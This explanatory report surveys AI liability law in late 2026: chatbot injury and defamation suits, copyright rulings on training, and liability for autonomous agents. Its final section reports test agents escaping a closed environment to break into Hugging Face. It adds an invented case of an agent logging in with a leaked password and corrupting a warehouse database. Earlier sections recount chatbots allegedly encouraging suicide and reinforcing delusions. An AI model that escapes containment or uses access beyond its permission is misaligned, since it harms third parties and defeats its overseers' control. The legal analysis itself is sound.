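Judges have let most of the prominent chatbot suits continue past the opening stage, and no jury appears to have decided one as of early December 2026. Chatbot developers have no statute like the ones Congress wrote for gun and vaccine makers, who used them to defeat injury suits. The closest is Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms, and courts have not settled whether it covers text that a model generates.

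### What plaintiffs must prove

Plaintiffs usually claim both negligence and product liability. For product liability, they must show that the chatbot is a product and that a defect in its design or warnings caused an injury the law compensates. Causation may be the hardest part, because many of these suits follow a suicide. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so a careless defendant was not legally considered its cause. Many courts now make exceptions, for instance when the defendant's conduct brought on the state of mind that led to the suicide.

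Developers try to end a case before a jury considers any of this. One of their three main defences is that a chatbot's output is not a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability covers physical things and the plaintiffs' complaint was about the ideas in the book. The judges accepted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products after mistakes in them led to plane crashes. The pharmacy chatbot that recommended ibuprofen to Paul Hadley, the hypothetical kidney patient, falls somewhere between a book and a chart. It gave him words, as a book does, but he used it to get an answer for his own situation, as a pilot uses a chart.

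Developers also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court accepted a First Amendment defense for Ozzy Osbourne's records, in a suit by parents whose 19-year-old son had killed himself after listening to them. A chatbot is a harder case because nobody at the company chose the particular words.

The remaining defence is Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Plaintiffs can often avoid it by suing over the service's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an appeals court let the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash continue their suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because the filter was Snap's own work. Chatbot plaintiffs can also argue that the developer's model generated the text.

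The last two defences are hard to combine, because a developer that calls the output its own speech can hardly claim that someone else provided it. It can reduce the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive the speech, as Character Technologies did in the first major case.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google, where both founders had worked.

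On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit continue. Futurism reported that she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But according to the Free Speech Center, she said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The title of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) therefore overstates the ruling, which left open whether the chatbot's output is speech.

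Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as weak age checks, and not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. That limit could hurt Hadley's case if his lawyer argues only that the chatbot gave bad advice, because the developer will compare that advice to the mushroom book. The lawyer would do better to argue that the developer built a system that failed to account for an illness Hadley had already mentioned.

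Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied components of a defective product. According to the lawyer's commentary in Bloomberg Government, Google had provided cloud services and specialised chips that Character.AI needed to operate. Conway also allowed Garcia's claim that the chatbots had deceived users by posing as real people or licensed professionals. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and did not address Section 230.

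The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and pointed out that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The law professor Eric Goldman suggested in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

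This case won't resolve which is right. Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits, including Garcia's, over injuries to young users, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The suits may still have helped change the product. In October 2025 the company, which was also under pressure from regulators and journalists, announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

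### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI responded that Adam had misused the service. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to loved ones, crisis hotlines and other help more than 100 times, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. A jury might take those referrals as proof that the safeguards worked, or that the system detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

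Two legal groups filed seven more suits that November. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases, whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties and concern the GPT-4o model, the plaintiffs' lawyers write in Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Coordination puts all the cases before one judge for pretrial proceedings, so a single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all twelve.

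Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service and therefore not subject to strict product liability, a question that was still open. One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. He alleges that the chatbot romanticised death and helped Mathias schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

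In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his sued in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case because the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims. His decision concerned timing, so it doesn't help much in predicting whether either estate will win.

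The same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account blocked after his former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A court can evidently act within days when the request is narrow and the developer has already done most of what the plaintiff wants.

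A widow is also suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

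### Section 230 and false statements

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but the rulings support a narrower claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, plaintiffs said Meta's generative AI had helped an advertiser build and polish its ads. In March 2026 a federal judge in California treated it as a question of fact whether Meta had contributed enough to lose its immunity. In a related case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, the judge dismissed a complaint that Facebook's algorithms had amplified scammers' ads, because Section 230 protects spreading someone else's content (Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026).

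Neither case involved a chatbot. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) describes Section 230's coverage of new generative products as a question of first impression, meaning that no court has decided it. Still, a chatbot that writes the whole reply contributes far more to the text than a tool that polishes an advertiser's draft. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court argument that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text. The defence therefore looks weak for Hadley's developer, though the law is unsettled.

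Google did not press a broad defence of this kind when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware over false statements that he was a sex offender. According to Adams's 2026 opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google assumed for the sake of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. It argued instead that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, publication to other people, or actual malice.

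In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied in full Google's motion to dismiss conservative activist Starbuck's defamation suit. Delaware judges let a claim continue if success is reasonably conceivable, a lower bar than the federal one. Starbuck's evidence included the chatbot's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that his complaint describes the chatbot as habitually producing falsehoods, so that statement is unreliable too. Adams would not rule out, before discovery, that the chatbot could examine its own programming (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

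OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* later in the process, at summary judgment. The Georgia court relied partly on ChatGPT's disclaimers and also found that the company's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent, according to Quinn Emanuel. Disclaimers may help developers less in injury suits. Hadley would not learn that ibuprofen can destroy weak kidneys from a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes.

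| Private suit | Court | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Georgia state court | OpenAI won at summary judgment, May 2025 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal court, Florida | Mostly survived a motion to dismiss, May 2025; settled, January 2026 |
| 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI | California state court | Pretrial stage; product question open |
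| Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI | Federal court, California | Judge refused to pause it, April 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Delaware state court | Survived a motion to dismiss, July 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting suit | Federal court, Florida | OpenAI sought dismissal, September 2026 |

### What juries did with social media

The closest completed test of these theories came from lawsuits against social media companies. In November 2025 a California judge, Carolyn Kuhl, again rejected the platforms' Section 230 arguments and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial (Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In March 2026 the jury in the first case found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had become addicted to their platforms. Days earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta failed to protect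 children from online predators (Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*).

The two awards came to more than $381 million, according to *Jury Verdicts Against Meta, Google Tee up Fight Over Tech Liability Shield* (Jones, 2026). New Mexico won $375 million, less than a day of Meta's revenue, and the California plaintiff, a young woman, won about $6 million. New Mexico's award was much larger because the state sued under its consumer protection law, which allows a penalty for each violation, while the young woman sought money for her own injuries.

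The California jury decided the case on negligence, including negligent design, rather than strict product liability. Kuhl had rejected the strict liability claims in 2023 because she thought the law of defective products fitted social media poorly. So if Schulman agrees with OpenAI that ChatGPT is a service, the families could still win, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

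Later rulings have gone both ways. In April the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not block the state's suit over Instagram's design (Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026)). In November a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts over children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). That ruling limits who can sue, but it probably has little effect on suits by families whose child was hurt.

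The comparison works best for chatbot suits about emotional dependence, because those plaintiffs also challenge features meant to hold a user's attention. It is less useful for Hadley, who used the app twice and got a wrong answer.

### Where the White House's preference appears

Republican officials are among OpenAI's most active opponents in court. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue the company. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and he wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Stan. On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Of the nine attorneys general, only Arizona's is a Democrat. Kentucky's Republican attorney general had already sued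 Character Technologies early in the year, a case Frances and Pierre (2026) mention.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, and the states also object to how the company collected children's data. Bernard and Hendrix think the suits resemble the states' claims against Meta, which Meta settled in August.

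These suits mostly fit the White House's March Framework, which would let states keep enforcing general laws such as those against deceptive advertising. Uthmeier goes further and wants Florida to heavily fine companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, and to make them pay victims (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). That is nearly the opposite of the protection for developers that the White House wants from Congress.

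Some of the pressure also comes from Trump's allies in Washington. In September 2025, Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley (Garcia 2025). That month, Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced their bill to let injured people sue developers. Dhillon Law Group, one of the firms representing Starbuck, was founded by Harmeet Dhillon, who now leads the Justice Department's civil rights division and has attacked Colorado's AI law.

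The Justice Department does not appear to have filed in any of these chatbot suits. Its filings for xAI in Colorado and Minnesota made the news, and a brief supporting OpenAI against a dead teenager's parents probably would have too. This is an inference from the lack of news coverage, because filings in state courts are hard to search. The department is willing to support OpenAI in a private dispute, since it has filed in the copyright litigation against the company.

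No judge in these cases appears to have cited federal AI policy as a reason for a ruling. Conway ruled seven months before Trump's order on state AI laws, so she could not have relied on it. She ruled mostly against the developers, even though George H. W. Bush appointed her. Adams decided Google's motion four months after the Framework appeared and relied on established defamation precedents.

This is weak evidence that courts would resist the White House, because the administration has apparently not asked these judges for anything. If the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in Schulman's court arguing that ChatGPT is a service, his response would be much better evidence. The White House has reasons to stay out. It says it wants to protect children, and supporting OpenAI would mean opposing Republican attorneys general.

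### Germany and the European Union

American developers also face these questions in Europe. DLA Piper (2026) describes a German court that rejected a company's argument that its chatbot was a third party. The court barred the company from repeating the chatbot's false claims but allowed an appeal to the country's highest civil court. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose chatbot had given wrong advice about refunds. By the same reasoning, Hadley's pharmacy chain could not avoid responsibility by blaming the chatbot.

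The European Union has settled by legislation that software, including AI systems, is a product. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm. A developer can be liable for a defect that arises after release if it still controls the software's updates.

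Each member state has to put these rules into its own law, and the previous rules still cover older products. Under the new rules, a German patient in Hadley's position could skip the argument over whether a newly released chatbot is a product, which has occupied American courts since *Garcia*. But the patient would probably receive much less money, because European courts generally award far smaller sums for pain and suffering and rarely award punitive damages.

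## How are courts ruling on copyright and AI training?

On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department took OpenAI's side in the largest copyright case over AI training, though it appears to have stayed out of the chatbot injury suits. The federal government has more room to influence copyright than injury law because Congress wrote the copyright statute, only federal courts apply it, and the main defence, fair use, leaves judges a good deal of discretion.

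The rulings are split. In June 2025 two trial judges in San Francisco held that training a language model was fair use on the facts before them. In September 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia held that training a legal search engine was not fair use. The judge in the OpenAI case had not ruled by November 11.

### The four factors

A developer has to copy text in order to train a model on it. It collects the text, often by downloading it, and makes further copies to feed through the model, which learns from them to predict which words are likely to come next. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement unless a defence applies. For fair use, section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

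1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The statute gives no formula for weighing the four fair use factors. A use does better on the first factor if it is "transformative", meaning it adds something new with a different purpose instead of replacing the original. Under the second, novels get more protection than factual writing. The third seems to count against developers, because they copy whole books, but judges have mostly asked how much of the text reaches the public.

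The first and fourth fair use factors have decided the AI cases. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the trial judge found that the second and third factors favored Ross, the AI company, but Ross still lost.

The fourth factor is the hardest to apply because a model can cost an author money in several ways. Suppose a developer trains a model on a crime novelist's books. The model might reproduce her chapters, so that readers don't need to buy the books. The developer might have paid her for a licence if the law had required one. Or thousands of people might use the model to write cheap crime novels that copy nothing of hers but draw her readers away. Judges disagree about whether this last harm, called market dilution, counts.

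### Bartz and Kadrey

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books Anthropic had used to build its Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought millions of printed ones, which it cut from their bindings and scanned. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. He also allowed the scanning, because Anthropic had paid for those copies. He did not excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic had kept in a permanent library.

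Alsup rejected the dilution theory. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of competing books.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but he thought developers would usually have to pay anyway, because a model can flood the market with competing work. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a model can produce far more writing than any pupil. Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely raised the market-flooding argument and had offered no evidence for it. Chhabria stressed that his ruling applied only to those thirteen people. He also left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

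The judges disagree about whether copyright protects an author from competition by works that do not copy hers. Supporters of Alsup's view can argue that nobody owns a genre, and that a human novelist who learned from an author's books would owe her nothing. However, the statute requires courts to consider the effect of "the use" on the market for the work, which supports Chhabria's view. The use here is copying the author's book, and the effect may be that she sells fewer copies. Chhabria's remarks on dilution were dicta, meaning that the result did not depend on them, so they are not binding, but later plaintiffs can use them to decide what evidence to gather.

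Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. He then let the authors sue on behalf of others whose books were in it. Copyright owners can claim statutory damages for each work, ordinarily at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 480,000 books. At those statutory rates, damages for the same books would have been between $360 million and $72 billion.

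*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that a court approved Anthropic's settlement in July 2026 and calls the deal a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Alsup had held the training lawful and Anthropic was paying for how it got the books. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed his ruling.

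### The Copyright Office and its head

The Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, released a pre-publication version of a report on AI training on May 9, 2025, before either judge ruled. The office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It thought developers exceeded fair use when they used vast numbers of works commercially to produce competing content, especially if they had obtained the works illegally. It endorsed the market dilution theory, while acknowledging that the theory was untested.

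The next day the Trump administration dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter. Joe Morelle, a Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library of Congress, linked the firing to her refusal to endorse Elon Musk's plans to train AI on copyrighted works. The timing fits, but the firing may instead have followed from Trump's dismissal two days earlier of the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, who had appointed Perlmutter. Perlmutter sued, and an appeals court let her keep her job in the meantime. She was still challenging her removal in September 2026.

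If the report and the firing were signals, they conflicted. Judges Alsup and Chhabria ruled about six weeks later and disagreed about market dilution, so neither event seems to have influenced their decisions.

The report's length and detail gave it a reasonable claim to persuasive weight under *Skidmore*. A president can replace the head of an office and get a new report, but one that reversed the earlier report would have a weaker claim to that weight.

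The White House's March 2026 Framework called training lawful but left the decision to the courts. Less than six months later, the Justice Department told a court how it should rule.

### What the Justice Department argued

The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over AI training. In April 2025 a dozen of these cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). The Justice Department's 19-page statement of interest covers all of them (reproduced in The Intercept, *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026).

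The department asks Stein to judge collecting text, training on it and producing answers as separate stages of a developer's work. It relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling over Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, which told courts to analyse the specific use in dispute. It also cites *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the federal appeals court for New York, whose decisions bind Stein, approved Google's scanning of books to make them searchable.

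If Stein agrees, the Times can't use examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles to show that the training was unfair. Each reproduction would be judged separately. The department calls such outputs anomalies and says a tiny number of them could not justify a remedy that threatens training itself.

Sag, the copyright scholar who broadly supports the filing, thinks this argument is too categorical. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them, and argues that it would be artificial to treat those imitations as no evidence of why the developer copied the books. He would analyse training and output separately but let a developer's conduct at the output stage count when judging the training. He thinks a few reproduced articles prove little about a model like ChatGPT, which draws on an enormous range of text. Under his approach, the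 Times could still argue that reproduction was common in ordinary use, which the department's approach would rule out.

The department does not address how companies collect training data, which is the stage where Anthropic's $1.5 billion liability arose. Authors suing OpenAI also allege that OpenAI downloaded pirated books. Stein could accept everything in the filing and still leave OpenAI facing a very large claim.

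The department argues that training is transformative. It quotes both Alsup and Chhabria and relies on *Google v. Oracle*, the software case in which the first Trump administration backed the losing side. This is the most conventional part of the filing. Sag notes that courts used the same reasoning to approve search engines and plagiarism detectors.

The department argues that market dilution is not a harm copyright recognises, because a new work can hurt the market for an old one in the legal sense only if it is substantially similar to it. On this view, an AI-written article on the same subject as a Times article competes with it but does not replace its protected expression. The department says Chhabria erred by treating training and output as one continuous use. By his logic, it claims, Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked,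 would have owed Hemingway money every time she published.

The Didion example does not address Chhabria's main concern, which was scale, because one writer could not have filled the bookshops. The department responds that technological change cannot overturn fair use and that rewriting copyright law is a job for Congress. The White House, however, has asked Congress to stay out of the fair use question.

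In a footnote, the department dismisses Perlmutter's reasoning on dilution as "threadbare", mentions that she is contesting her removal, and cites *Loper Bright* to argue that she deserves no deference. Under that decision, the department gets no deference either. Its position is also newer than hers and was written for litigation.

The department argues that requiring licences would harm the country. It warns that a ruling against OpenAI would hold back American developers while rivals in countries with weaker copyright enforcement carried on. It adds that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, and that the fees would mainly subsidise "old mainstream media companies".

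This argument has a better legal footing here than it would in Paul Hadley's suit over a chatbot's medical advice, because the Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* that judges may weigh the public benefits of copying under the fourth fair use factor. But the department offers little evidence of how much harm licensing would do, and it takes no position on whether a licensing system is feasible. It concedes that publishers have already sold developers special access to their content. Sag thinks it should have argued that licensing cannot scale to the billions of works that developers need. The point about competition seems stronger, because a small developer could not absorb $1.5 billion as Anthropic could.

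### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Four weeks after the filing, a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. It had refused a licence to Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a rival search engine, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). Ross instead used training material from a contractor, LegalEase, that included headnotes. Lawyers who typed a question into Ross's product saw passages from court opinions, not headnotes.

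Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross shut down the next year, blaming the cost of the suit. Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) revised his 2023 opinion and rejected the fair use defence. Ross appealed before the case ended.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw by using them for a very similar purpose. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross argued that it had only trained on the headnotes and never displayed them. The judges treated training as an intermediate step towards a rival product and found the use "minimally transformative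 at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

Thomson Reuters also claimed that Ross had damaged an emerging market in licences for AI training data. Bibas had accepted this, writing that the effect on a potential market was enough. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised Bibas for barely engaging with the relevant precedents, but thought the finding of harm might be reasonable because Ross meant to replace Westlaw.

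Counting lost licence fees can be circular, because an author loses a fee only if she had a right to charge one, and the fair use defence is supposed to settle whether she had that right. Chhabria rejected the claim for this reason. The appeals court above Stein limited the problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about photocopied journal articles, by counting only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Each licence a publisher sells to a developer makes it easier to show that the market for training licences meets this test.

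Mills reads the Third Circuit as holding that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. This reading goes much further than the court's summary of its holding, which relies on direct competition and similarity of purpose and does not mention licensing.

| Who | Does reproducing the work count as harm? | Do lost licence fees for training count? | Does market dilution count? |
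|---|---|---|---|
| Alsup, *Bartz* | Authors did not allege it | No | No |
| Chhabria, *Kadrey* | Yes, but Meta's model gave at most 50 words of any book | No, circular | Yes, with evidence |
| Copyright Office | Yes | Yes, where licensing is feasible | Yes |
| Justice Department | Only when judging outputs | Says fees would hurt competition | No |
| Bibas, *Ross* | Users never saw the headnotes | Yes, even in a potential market | Not at issue |

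The Third Circuit "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's system found existing passages and did not generate text. Lawyers still expect the court's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in suits over generative models. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sums up the rights holders' view. Some plaintiffs will be able to sue in Delaware, where the ruling binds trial judges, because many large companies are incorporated there.

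Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, and an editor arguably has little choice of wording when a headnote closely follows a judge's words.

### What Ross can show about the filing

All three judges appear to have agreed, since Authors Alliance attributes the holding to the whole panel and reports of the ruling mention no dissent. Barack Obama appointed Felipe Restrepo, Joe Biden appointed Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, and Trump appointed Emil Bove, who had been his criminal defence lawyer and then a senior Justice Department official. Trump also appointed Bibas, whose ruling they upheld. Alsup and Chhabria, who accepted fair use, are Clinton and Obama appointees. If judges were ruling for the president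 who chose them, one would expect the opposite, though Ross had closed five years earlier and Trump had little reason to care what happened to it.

The panel knew about the Justice Department's filing when it ruled against Ross, an AI company. Ross had drawn the judges' attention to the filing, and Thomson Reuters had replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

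That is still weak evidence that courts will resist the government. The department addressed its filing to Stein and argued about language models. The Third Circuit had heard the appeal on June 11, nearly twelve weeks before the filing. Appeals judges usually take a preliminary vote soon after argument, and MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use not copyrightability* reported that the three judges on this panel already seemed ready to confront the AI training question. Stevens & Lee thought they sounded sceptical of Ross.

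The ruling is also mostly compatible with the filing. The department argued that training is fair because its purpose differs from that of the original work, but Ross's purpose was much the same as Westlaw's. They conflict on one point, because the department wants judges to consider training by itself and the Third Circuit looked at the product the training was for. If Stein did the same, the Times could argue that ChatGPT competes with it by answering questions about the news.

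### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider that the Trump administration had backed in a copyright case. Record companies had sued Cox for continuing to serve customers whom they had repeatedly accused of sharing pirated music. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court later threw out the award but still held Cox liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

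In *Cox v. Sony*, the justices ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is not liable merely because it knows some customers will use its service to infringe. It is liable only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but thought this rule too narrow.

*Cox* probably helps developers when a user makes a chatbot reproduce a song or an article, because the user may be the main infringer. It does not help with training, where the developer makes the copies itself. It is also weak evidence about political influence, since a result that all nine justices supported probably didn't depend on the government's help.

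### The motions before Stein

In September the parties in the OpenAI litigation asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. On November 6 he approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs. According to Hendrix's list, publishers, record labels, Hollywood unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the plaintiffs, while libraries, digital-rights groups, technology trade associations and Authors Alliance support OpenAI and Microsoft. Sag and the Wikimedia Foundation each filed in support of neither party. The talent agency Creative Artists Agency, joined by the director Steven Soderbergh, officially advocates no outcome in its brief but argues that training licences are workable, which Sag disputes.

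This case is harder for the developer than *Kadrey* was because the plaintiffs have had more than a year since Chhabria's opinion to collect evidence of dilution, and because Stein has taken claims about outputs seriously. In October 2025, he let authors continue with a claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe their books, after looking at its summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Conflicting evidence on market harm could also send the question to a jury.

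A win for OpenAI would not by itself show that the Justice Department had persuaded Judge Stein, a Clinton appointee with no obvious reason to please Trump. Judge Alsup had already made most of the department's legal arguments, and OpenAI and many of the amici make similar ones. The department also chose to file in a court bound by *Authors Guild v. Google*, one of the best precedents a developer could have.

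Better evidence would be a ruling that depended on one of the filing's distinctive arguments, such as its warning about foreign rivals or its claim that licence fees would entrench the largest companies. A ruling that OpenAI must pay would be clearer, because a judge would have read and rejected the government's position in a case the government chose.

### Germany and Britain

American developers are also subject to copyright rulings abroad. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court inferred that the model had memorised the lyrics, and held that storing them this way was itself copying. It also held that Europe's exception for text and data mining did not cover this copying. The decision was open to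 appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different model. Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because it did not store them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over generated images that carried its watermark.

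The Munich court used a model's output as evidence of what had happened in training, which the Justice Department asks Stein not to do. If its ruling stands, OpenAI will need a licence for those lyrics in Germany even if Stein accepts all the department's arguments.

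## Who is liable when an AI agent acts on its own?

In the copyright cases, people at a company decided to copy the books, but an AI agent, a system that acts with little human direction at each step, can do harm that nobody decided on. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No American court appears to have decided who is liable for a break-in like that. Judges could apply several bodies of law, which could make different parties liable.

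In an invented example, furniture shop owner Dana Whitlock pays a logistics company for an AI agent. The logistics company, which is the deployer, built the agent on a developer's model. Whitlock asks the agent when a late shipment of chairs will arrive. The warehouse's tracking page is down, so the agent searches the web, finds a password that a warehouse employee posted by mistake, and logs in to the warehouse's internal system. While looking for the chairs, it corrupts the inventory database. The warehouse closes for three days and loses $400,000.

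### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the warehouse would not have to prove that anyone foresaw this particular break-in, because courts usually ask only whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable. Legal experts told the Independent Tribune in *When AI goes rogue* that this gets easier to show as incidents accumulate. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may also treat an agent's unexpected conduct as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

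| | Was a break-in foreseeable? | Who controlled the risk? | Did their choices cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if its tests showed agents working around obstacles | It trained the model but did not choose the agent's access | Yes, if a safer model would have stopped at the login page |
| Deployer | Probably, after the summer's publicity | It could have required a person to approve every login | Yes, and most directly |
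| Whitlock | Hardly | She only gave the task | Her request started it, but the link is probably too remote |

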